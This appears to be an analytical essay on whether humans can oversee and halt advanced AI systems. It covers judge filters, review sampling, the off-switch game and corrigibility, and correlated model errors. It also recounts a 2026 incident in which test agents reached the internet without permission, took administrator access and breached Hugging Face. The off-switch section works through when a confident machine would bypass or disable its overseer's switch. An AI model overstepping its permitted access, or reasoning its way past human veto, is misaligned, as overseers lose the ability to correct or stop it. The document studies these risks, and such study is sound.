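### Systems built to be checked

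*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI system and proposes building verifiable ones instead. Designers would start from a small set of components that provably have the property they want, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. For example, a standard neural network always finishes its computation because it consists of a finite number of additions, multiplications and simple functions, each of which takes a fixed time.

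If a system always halts, its owner could in principle test it on every possible input, but this would take far too long. An input of *L* bits has 2^*L* possible values, so at 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, a computer testing a billion inputs a second would need about 40 trillion years. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter, in which a second program, the judge, examines each output before it takes effect. If the judge approves the output, it goes through. Otherwise, the system substitutes a default that the judge is known to accept. The lending agent's default might be to leave the credit line alone and call a person. The filter blocks any output the judge would reject, whatever the model inside does.

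The guarantee is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. A judge that keeps a probability between 0 and 1 is easy to write, but one that checks whether a loan decision serves the bank would have to contain everything the bank wants, which its managers already failed to put into the instruction. If they use a proxy instead and have the judge approve every cancellation that lowers defaults, the filter will provably enforce the wrong policy.

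Agents are also harder to check because they run a model repeatedly. Each run may finish while the loop around it never does, and a judge that examines one output at a time may miss their combined effect. A thousand cancellations could each look reasonable and still leave a town without credit. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps. This ensures that the agent halts, but the judge could still miss the combined effect of the cancellations. The filter also needs a safe default for every situation, and sometimes none exists. For example, leaving a credit line open could be a mistake if the borrower may be a fraud.

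### Yampolskiy's case that full control is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy (2020), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a much broader claim in *On Controllability of AI*, that nobody can fully control an advanced AI. He distinguishes four kinds of control, using a self-driving car as the example. Under explicit control, the car brakes as soon as the passenger tells it to stop, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and takes the passenger to the gym because a workout would do him good. Explicit control is dangerous because the car obeys literally, and under delegated control the passenger is no longer in charge. Yampolskiy concludes that no kind of control can guarantee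 both safety and human authority.

*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) offers a proof against explicit control that consists of one order, "Disobey!" An AI that obeys this order has disobeyed, and an AI that disobeys it has not followed the order either. This establishes that no system can carry out every order an owner could give. But no human employee could carry out this order either, and an owner loses nothing by never giving it.

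Yampolskiy's case against delegated control is philosophical. He argues that if an AI acted on what wiser and better-informed people would want, it would be serving those people and not us. He treats implicit and aligned control as trade-offs and sketches a curve on which control falls as capability rises, but he doesn't derive the curve.

Yampolskiy then borrows theorems from other fields. Under one, by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. People who can't model a superintelligence therefore could not regulate it perfectly. The theorem is sound, but it applies only to the best possible regulator. A thermostat is imperfect because it reacts only after the room has cooled, but it still keeps people warm. Yampolskiy presents these results largely as quotations and concedes that he has had to "cherry-pick"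 them.

In interviews, Yampolskiy relies more on analogy. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments from a long-running podcast into their premises. In Yampolskiy's argument, he starts from the impossibility of a perpetual motion machine and likens permanent control of a superintelligence to a "perpetual safety machine". He adds that such control would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a century or more, and that an existential mistake allows no second attempt. The laws of thermodynamics rule out perpetual motion, but nobody has found a comparable law about safety, so the comparison assumes what it is meant to show. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, argued on the same podcast that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. Koçak and colleagues find that the two men agree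 about how capable AI is today. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures, and no theorem settles either question.

The point about second attempts deserves more weight than the analogy. If the chance of an irreversible catastrophe is only 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century is about 9.5% (1 − 0.999^100). An error rate that would be excellent in lending could be intolerable where a single error is irreversible. This is a reason to keep an AI system away from irreversible decisions, but it does not prove that its owners cannot control it.

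### How many decisions a reviewer can see

Suppose the bank's agent makes 10,000 decisions a day, ten of them harmful, and the reviewers have time to examine 100. If they choose at random, the number of harmful decisions they can expect to see each day is

10 × 100 / 10,000 = 0.1,

or one every ten days. Over those ten days the other 99 harmful decisions take effect unseen. On about nine days in ten the reviewers find nothing wrong, which their managers may mistake for good news. And all this assumes that a reviewer recognises a harmful decision when she sees one.

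The bank can do much better by ranking decisions according to what is at stake, for instance the amount of money a customer could lose, and sending the top of the list to the reviewers. How much better depends on where the harmful decisions are. This table gives the number that reviewers would expect to see each day:

| Where the ten harmful decisions are | 100 at random | Top 100 by stakes | Top 80 and 20 at random |
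|---|---|---|---|
| Eight in the top 80, two below the top 100 | 0.1 | 8 | 8 |
| All below the top 100 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 |

If large stakes and harm usually go together, ranking decisions by their stakes is about 80 times as effective as picking them at random. If the harm lies in many small decisions, ranking is worse than random picking, because reviewers never look at the bottom of the list. Reserving 20 places for random picks barely reduces the benefit of ranking in the first case, but in the second it finds a harmful decision only once every 50 days.

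Ranking also fails when the estimate of the stakes comes from the same source as the mistake. If an agent misreads a data feed and believes that a sound business has closed, it will rank cancelling the business's credit as trivial. A superintelligence would probably estimate stakes better than the bank could, but reviewers who used its estimates would be relying on the system they were supposed to check.

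Sampling works much better for finding out whether something is generally wrong. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors pick pieces of work at an AI laboratory and question the people responsible, without AI help, to see whether they understand what they approved. If a fraction *f* of the work would fail, the number of random audits needed to find at least one failure with probability *p* is ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *f*), rounded up. A 99% chance of finding one takes 17 audits if the failure rate is 25%, and 90 if it is 5%. For the bank's agent, where 0.1% of decisions are harmful, the same formula gives 4,603 reviews, which would take 46 days. When failures are rare, the paper therefore advises auditors to look for signs of trouble instead of relying on chance.

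### Code review under pressure

Software companies have already had to review far more work than before. Programmers submit their changes as pull requests, which colleagues normally read before merging them into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged, and about ten months later they had roughly done so.

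The company's volume of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. By rough arithmetic, people commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that went through without a human comment quadrupled.

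Even so, He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps many of the lost reviews had rarely caught problems. But these measures would miss security holes, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain, and the company was unusually keen on AI. The study establishes that human checking declined under pressure, but not that this did any harm.

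Open-source projects show a similar decline in attention. Bodkin and colleagues examined pull requests from 224 organisations and found that between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of its earlier level for changes with detectable AI use and to 46% for the rest. Since the rate fell for both, the volume of code may matter more than who or what wrote it. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a separate study of open-source projects, found that most changes people made together with AI closed without explicit review.

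Some researchers at AI laboratories say they have largely stopped reading code. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". This is unsurprising given how much work each researcher's agents now do, but it means that a person's approval may not show that they read what they approved.

### Judging a decision one could not have made

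More reviewers would ease the shortage of time, but they would not help if nobody could tell a good decision from a bad one. The broadest evidence on how well people and AI work together is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that each compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two working alone.

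Whether people and the AI did better together than either did alone depended on who was better to begin with. When people classified pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When they spotted fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. People who were good at the task knew when to overrule the AI, while those who were bad at it overruled the AI when it was right.

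If that pattern holds, human review of a superintelligence would usually make its decisions worse. But the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023 and measured average accuracy, whereas an owner may care more about rare disasters. A reviewer who wrongly overturns 50 good loan decisions a day, at a cost of $100 each, costs the bank about $150,000 a month. She is still worth having if she prevents one $1 million mistake in that time, but the experiments did not test whether she could recognise it.

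Relying on AI may also weaken the skills that checking requires. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. They also cite older experiments in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked more carefully and deferred less to the machine. But accountability can't enable a reviewer to understand reasoning that is beyond her.

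People often trust experts whose reasoning they can't follow. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can choose a surgeon by survival rates, and an owner might judge an AI system by its results in the same way. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, traces a version of this idea to the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority can be legitimate if people do better by following it, even when they don't understand its reasons. But Raz also required that people be able to assess the authority's record for themselves, and Rost argues that a very large gap in ability between people and an AI system threatens this too. The gap would also weaken several safeguards at once, because holding a system to account, contesting its decisions and correcting it all depend on somebody noticing that it has gone wrong.

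A record without disasters is also only limited evidence that a system is safe. After *n* decisions without a disaster, an owner can be 95% confident only that the disaster rate is below about 3/*n*. After a thousand such decisions, that limit is 0.3%, and lowering it to one in a million takes three million. This calculation assumes that the system and its circumstances stay the same, which they won't if the developer updates the model every few months.

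### Answers that are easy to check and results that come late

Some work is far easier to check than to produce. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Formal proofs are the best case, because a simple program can check every step. The reader must still check that the statement proved is the one she wanted, but she can do that without understanding the proof.

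A bank could give its AI agent rules precise enough for software to check. The software could verify that the agent never cancels more than 50 credit lines a day, or that no customer loses credit without a missed payment. Such checks work equally well on a simple agent and on a superintelligence, as long as the data are correct and the agent can't alter the checker. They can't establish that a particular cancellation is wise, because nobody knows how to express that as a precise rule.

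Many of the most important decisions can be judged only by results that arrive years later, if at all. A thirty-year mortgage may look sound for a decade, and a drug's side effects may take as long to appear. Worse, a bank never learns which of the businesses it turned away would have repaid, though it eventually learns which of its borrowers went bankrupt. If the agent cancels a sound firm's credit and the firm then collapses for lack of cash, the bank's records will make the decision look right. An owner who waits for such evidence will have let thousands of similar decisions take effect, and some of the evidence will be misleading.

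## Whether a system can be stopped in time

A harmful decision that gets past every check may still do little damage if the owner stops the system early. The argument's third premise is that owners can't always do so. Besides an off switch, they need people to notice that something is wrong, decide that it is bad enough to justify a halt, carry out the halt, and then repair whatever they can.

Harm builds up until the halt takes effect, so as an approximation

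loss = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to decide + time to halt).

Suppose the bank's lending agent is wrongly cancelling 20 credit lines a minute. If the night shift takes 30 minutes to notice, 20 to decide and 10 to hold the orders, 1,200 businesses lose their credit. An instant switch would spare 200 of them, while an alarm after five minutes would spare 500.

The approximation assumes a steady rate of harm. If the harm starts at $1 million a minute and the rate doubles every ten minutes, the total after 45 minutes is about $312 million, with nearly a third of it occurring in the last five minutes.

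### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a fast but unintelligent program. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

In the preceding days Knight had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held an old function, out of use since 2003, which split a customer's order into smaller ones. The function had originally counted the shares already traded and stopped when the order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the function. When the market opened, 212 customer orders activated it. It no longer stopped when an order was full,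 and it sent out millions of orders over about 45 minutes.

Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute. This is only an average, because the loss came from billions of dollars' worth of unwanted positions that Knight still held when the orders stopped.

Knight's staff could have noticed the fault an hour and a half before the market opened. From 8:01, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned it, but Knight had not designed these as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy.

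Knight also had no procedure for halting the system when it malfunctioned and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it from the market, so its technicians looked for the fault while the system kept sending orders. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too. At the average rate of loss, disconnecting the system after five minutes, even without knowing what was wrong, would have saved about $400 million.

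The account had a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. At that morning's average pace, the account would have exceeded the limit in about a second. No person can react that fast, which is the argument for automatic halts such as market circuit breakers.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. In October 2011, a mistake with test data had cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not consider whether its other systems could send bad orders.

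### Harm that continues after a halt

Irreversible harm is damage that no later correction or payment can undo. The formula fails for such harm because it models loss as growing over time until the system is stopped.

Some irreversible harm happens all at once. If an agent deletes the only copy of a hospital's records in one second, the records are lost whether the staff take a minute or an hour to notice the deletion, decide what to do and halt the agent.

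Other harm continues after the system has stopped. The bank can reinstate a credit line in the morning, but the credit won't bring back staff the business has already lost after missing its payroll. After the July 2026 breach by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face revoked and replaced the affected credentials, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). This made the stolen credentials useless, but no similar remedy exists for private data that somebody has already copied.

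Amodei gave an extreme example in September 2026, warning that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Those computers could stay infected even after the developer switched off the agents. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that cybersecurity experts have questioned how realistic such a takeover is, because the internet is fragmented and the botnet would need a lot of resources. But a much smaller botnet could also outlast the agents that built it.

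Protection against irreversible harm has to come before the action, through a delay, an approval or a limit on what the agent can reach. If the bank holds every cancellation for a day, its staff have a day to notice a problem and decide what to do before any customer is hurt. But the hold also delays every justified cancellation by a day. A hospital could not delay emergency treatment this way, because waiting may itself do irreversible harm.

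### The off-switch game

A machine might try to prevent a halt even without a survival instinct, because almost any task gives it a reason to stay on. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine would prefer to leave its off switch working.

In the game, a machine can take an action at once without human oversight, switch itself off, or propose the action to a person and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the machine off, which is worth zero. The machine's goal is to do what is best for the person, but the action's value to her is uncertain to the machine.

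Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because she will allow a good action and block a bad one. They also prove that waiting is strictly better whenever the machine is uncertain whether the action would be good or bad.

People make mistakes, however. Take an action worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. Waiting for a person who never errs is worth 9, because she blocks the bad action. If she errs with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

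9(1 − *e*) − 2*e* = 9 − 11*e*.

This is more than 7 only if *e* is below 2/11, or about 0.18. If the machine expects her to be wrong more often than that, then by its own estimate, bypassing her serves her interests better.

The more confident the machine is, the less human error it will tolerate. If it puts the probability that the action is good at *p*, and *p* is above two-thirds, so that acting beats switching off, the limit on *e* is 2(1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*):

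| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Most it can gain by waiting | Human error it will tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.00 | 6.00 | 46% |
| 90% | 7.00 | 2.00 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.70 | 0.20 | 2.0% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 0.02 | 0.2% |

If the machine's confidence is justified, the person is better off on average when it ignores her. But an overconfident machine may ignore her when it should wait. For example, if an action has a 90% chance of being good for her and she errs 5% of the time, waiting for her decision is worth 8.45 on average and acting without it is worth 7. A machine that puts the chance at 99% instead calculates 9.40 for waiting and 9.70 for acting. It therefore acts without her, which leaves her 1.45 worse off on average than if it had waited.

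The example uses a single error rate for every decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people err mostly when little is at stake. If the machine's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over its next best option is

σ² × *s* − |μ| × *c*.

Here *s* measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises, and *c* is the chance that she overrules the machine's best guess. A machine therefore has more reason to wait for her decision when it is unsure and she can tell good actions from bad ones. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool has little reason to let him switch it off, because its task is clear and he can't judge its driving.

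A designer could make the machine less confident than the evidence warrants, but it would then make worse choices. In simulations, this effect was larger when the machine had more actions to choose from, and a superintelligence would presumably have a great many.

### Objections and later work on shutdown

The off-switch game assumes a machine that pursues whatever its owner wants, and nobody knows how to guarantee that training will produce one. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers a system that treats its goal as settled. For such a system, human override is only an obstacle, whatever the goal is. The paper accepts the off-switch game as an exception, but only while the system's uncertainty is well calibrated and people intervene for good enough reasons.

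In the game Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe, the machine can learn about the person's wishes only from what she does with the switch. They point out that a machine with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. A superintelligence could have such a source, since it could learn a great deal about people from what they have written. Critics argue that once a system has learned all it expects to learn from people, it no longer has a reason to wait for them, a related difficulty they call the problem of fully updated deference.

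Later papers relax some of the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any beliefs the machine might hold and any pattern of human error, and proves that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) argues that the machine in that version never learns the person's preferences, and so models those preferences as messages to the machine. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the person and the machine have the same information. This matters for a superintelligence because even a perfectly rational person will block good actions and allow bad ones if she lacks the relevant information, and to the machine this looks the same as a high error rate.

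Other research tries to make systems corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them or switch them off. Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015 to adjust a machine's goal so that it would not mind being shut down. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, they found that this made the machine indifferent at best, so it would have no reason to disable its switch or to keep it working. Orseau and Armstrong showed in 2016 that, with some limits on how often people interrupt, certain learning systems can still learn the best behaviour for their goal as if nobody had interrupted them. This removes one side effect of interruption, but it doesn't give a system that can already plan around its switch any reason to leave the switch alone.

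Some disobedience would also serve the owner. *The Veto Variable* cites work by Milli and colleagues which finds that when people are not perfectly rational, a machine that acts on their underlying preferences can do better for them than one that follows orders literally. But an owner who can't follow the machine's reasoning can't tell helpful disobedience from harmful. If the possible harm is irreversible, she has good reason to insist on a veto, even though using it will sometimes make things worse.

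These results concern idealised machines making a single decision. They show what a well-designed system would have reason to do, but nobody has established that current models reason about their off switches this way.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of the models' cybersecurity skills. OpenAI's technical report describes no attempt by the agents to prevent their own shutdown. The delay in stopping them came from people who didn't notice the problem or didn't think it warranted a halt.

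| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | An agent using an unapproved channel and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no halt |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff, after an automatic alert | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to a cybersecurity test | They advised that stopping the test was not required |
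| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | A shared software service had failed, and agents had gained administrator access to it | They took the service offline and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 13–16 July | Hugging Face | An intrusion by AI agents, running on a model it could not identify | It contained the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face's announcement | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
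| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Unusual activity in its research systems | Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Evidence linking its agents to the breach | It told Hugging Face, and told the public on 21 July |

The clearest missed opportunity came with the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Qubit's *A bíró, aki ott sem volt*, a Hungarian account of the incident, points out that continuing was still a purely human decision at that point. That decision may have looked better at the time than it does in hindsight, because the test was supposed to measure hacking ability, so staff who saw signs of hacking had an innocent explanation.

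The response in early July resembles Knight's after its loss on test data. OpenAI's staff fixed the weakness they had found and restarted the tests, but those in charge did not understand that the agents had been communicating with one another. The team that had seen signs of this in May either had not reached them or had not made clear why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company both missed warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the company should have responded sooner to some early signals.

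More than eight days passed between the first intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems and the alert of 19 July. OpenAI's staff then took another five and a half hours to begin halting the tests, and during that time the agents gained further access to OpenAI's own systems. By then Hugging Face had ended the intrusion into its network without knowing whose agents were behind it. OpenAI owned the agents and had every right to stop them, but Hugging Face exercised effective control. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI named its models as the source five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

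OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is OpenAI's own, and the company improved the monitoring after learning what to look for. Paging the team also does not by itself stop a system, as the June alert had shown.

In June, the test continued because nobody had made the case for stopping it. A new rule reverses that default for the most severe alerts by requiring responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. If a needless pause costs $1 million and an unchecked incident costs $100 million, pausing makes sense whenever the chance of a real incident is above 1%, so an owner should expect most justified pauses to turn out unnecessary. Staff may come to resent the unnecessary pauses and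 start dismissing alerts too quickly.

The rule would still be far too slow for some systems. OpenAI aims to send the notification within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, so the whole process could take up to an hour. Knight lost its $460 million in 45 minutes. OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems, but in August it was still developing the tools.

### Pausing training and recalling copies already in use

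OpenAI was able to stop its models once it decided to. By 23 July its staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of models mainly responsible for the breach. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. It then found another version from the same family still running, and shut that down on 29 July.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on the latest models it intended to release. On 26 August, some of OpenAI's research was slowly resuming under new controls, but its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company says the safety work came at significant cost and delayed its research.

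These pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the argument, that competition makes it impossible for a developer to stop at all. They are weaker evidence that owners can stop in time, because they came after the breach. Training is also the easiest thing to halt, since it runs on computers the developer controls and the developer mainly loses time and money by pausing. Only a few of OpenAI's staff had used the main model involved in the breach, but the company still took ten days after the July alert to shut down the last version it found.

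Copies working for customers are harder to halt. Pausing the training of the next model does not stop them, and OpenAI says its products remained available throughout the July incident. If a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can cut off every customer at once, but this stops the useful work along with the harmful. It may also interrupt agents halfway through a task, for example after they have taken money out of one account but before they have paid it into another. The bank could halt only its own lending agent, provided it noticed the problem and had staff who could take over the loans. The more its business depended on the agent, the more reluctant it would be to halt it.

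A developer can't recall a model that other people have downloaded. In July, Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with models on other companies' servers, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. The model's developer could not have blocked this useful work, and for the same reason it could not stop a downloaded copy that was doing harm.

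## Why many AI systems make the same mistake at once

Correlated error is the tendency of separate systems to make the same mistake at the same time. If a hundred banks rent lending agents built on the same model, and the model misreads a certain kind of company account, all hundred may refuse loans to the same sound businesses in the same week. Stopping one bank's agent does not correct the mistake at the others. This can happen without any contact between the banks, so correlated error can do wide harm even if the branching ratio, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes, is zero.

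Suppose each of the 100 banks has a 1% chance of a serious error on any given day. If they err independently, ten or more will err on the same day less than once in ten million days. If they all follow one model, all 100 will err together on one day in a hundred. On average, one bank errs per day in both cases, so a bank that looked only at its own record would see no difference.

A shared model is only one possible cause. Banks with different models may still buy the same data feed, depend on the same supplier of risk software, or follow the same rule about when to cut lending. Their models may also have learned from much the same text.

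### Why adding firms does not average the error away

Let *n* systems each estimate the same quantity, such as the default rate on a type of loan. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average error adds up *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ², then divides the total by *n*². This gives

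σ²[1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)ρ].

The expression equals σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]. Adding firms shrinks only the second term, so the variance can never fall below ρσ². With σ² set to 1, the variance of the average is:

| Correlation ρ | 1 system | 10 systems | 100 systems | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

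*n* such systems are equivalent to *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] independent ones. When the correlation ρ is 0.4, a hundred systems are equivalent to about 2.5 independent ones, and so are a million.

### How often language models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest measurement of shared errors. It compares pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong, using answers from two public leaderboards. On the leaderboard with 71 models, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the leaderboard with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

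Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. Buyers can't always tell which models are alike. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, though neither company had publicly described a link between them.

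Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or 0.3%. Some of these shared rejections were presumably correct, since any competent model should reject a plainly unsuitable applicant.

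Agreement on multiple-choice questions can also exaggerate the problem, because it depends partly on how tempting the wrong options are (*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, 2026). Tests that ask for a number avoid this. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In a test of rough numerical estimates, the errors of 15 small models had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. An error in the answer key would also look like a shared mistake, but the paper reporting that test, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), checked for this and found that suspect answers explained little of the correlation.

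Switching to another supplier seems to give a bank only limited protection against shared mistakes. When *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used language models to judge other models' answers, the errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between two versions of Gemini. By the formula above, six leading judges were equivalent to 1.88 independent ones. Pairing a leading model with a weaker, freely downloadable one cut the correlation to 0.07, but the weaker models also made more mistakes. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found a modest benefit from mixing model families among models that interpret images, with correlations of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families.

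Shared mistakes make it less useful to check an agent's decisions by asking a second model. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

An average correlation can still understate how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 15 leading models tested were wrong at once on 16 of 480 questions, or about 3%, far more than their pairwise correlations would predict. The exact rate is uncertain because 16 questions is a small sample, but a bank that used the table above to plan for disasters would probably underestimate the risk.

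All of these studies used test questions or simulations, and none followed firms making real decisions. More accurate models shared more errors, and if that pattern extends to superintelligence, a few highly capable systems might make very few mistakes but make most of them together. This extrapolates from much weaker models, however.

### A better algorithm that makes decisions worse

People usually compare such uniformity to a field planted with a single crop, which does well until the wrong disease arrives. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that uniformity can do harm even without such a shock. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that gives every user the same ranking. The firms then choose in random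 order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, one good and two equally weak. Each firm's own evaluator ranks the good applicant first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%. The algorithm ranks her first 80% of the time, second 10% and third 10%. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two names on the same list, so they miss her the 10% of the time she is third. If both use their own evaluators, they miss her only when the first firm doesn't rank her first (30%) and the second firm then prefers the remaining weak applicant (22.5%). The chance that both happen is 6.75%.

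The two firms do better together with the less accurate human evaluators because the second firm's judgment is independent of the first's. But each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both will adopt it. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two general conditions on how the rankings err, there is always some algorithm more accurate than the human evaluators that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them worse off together.

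The theorem doesn't say that every shared algorithm does so. In the example, the algorithm does better once it ranks the good applicant first more than 86.5% of the time, and a perfect shared ranking would be best. The loss may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on it in a related model of hiring and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare there. But total welfare in these models means the quality of the people hired, so it leaves out what happens to an applicant whom every firm rejects for the same bad reason.

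### The floor under a fleet's risk

Sriram Nagaraj of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve Board carry the problem over to agents that act. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary monograph that gives only their own views, start with a single agent:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach.

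If each step has a chance *h* of doing harm, the probability of at least one harm over *T* steps without review is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by the chance that nobody detects and repairs it in time. Reach is the number of accounts, records or systems the action can affect.

Suppose the lending agent has a 0.1% chance of a harmful action at each step and takes 50 steps between reviews. The chance of at least one harmful action between reviews is then 4.9%. The harm is $2,000 per customer, but the bank repairs 60% of cases, which reduces the average to $800. If the agent's actions can affect 1,000 customers, the expected harm is about $39,000. With 500 steps between reviews, it would be about $315,000. Under Nagaraj and Lee's formula, harm grows slightly more slowly than in proportion to the number of steps, although they describe it as growing faster.

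Multiplying three separate averages can also underestimate expected loss, because one event may worsen all three factors. An attacker who takes over an agent makes harmful actions more likely, hides them from the people who would repair the damage, and extends what the agent can reach. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the separate averages.

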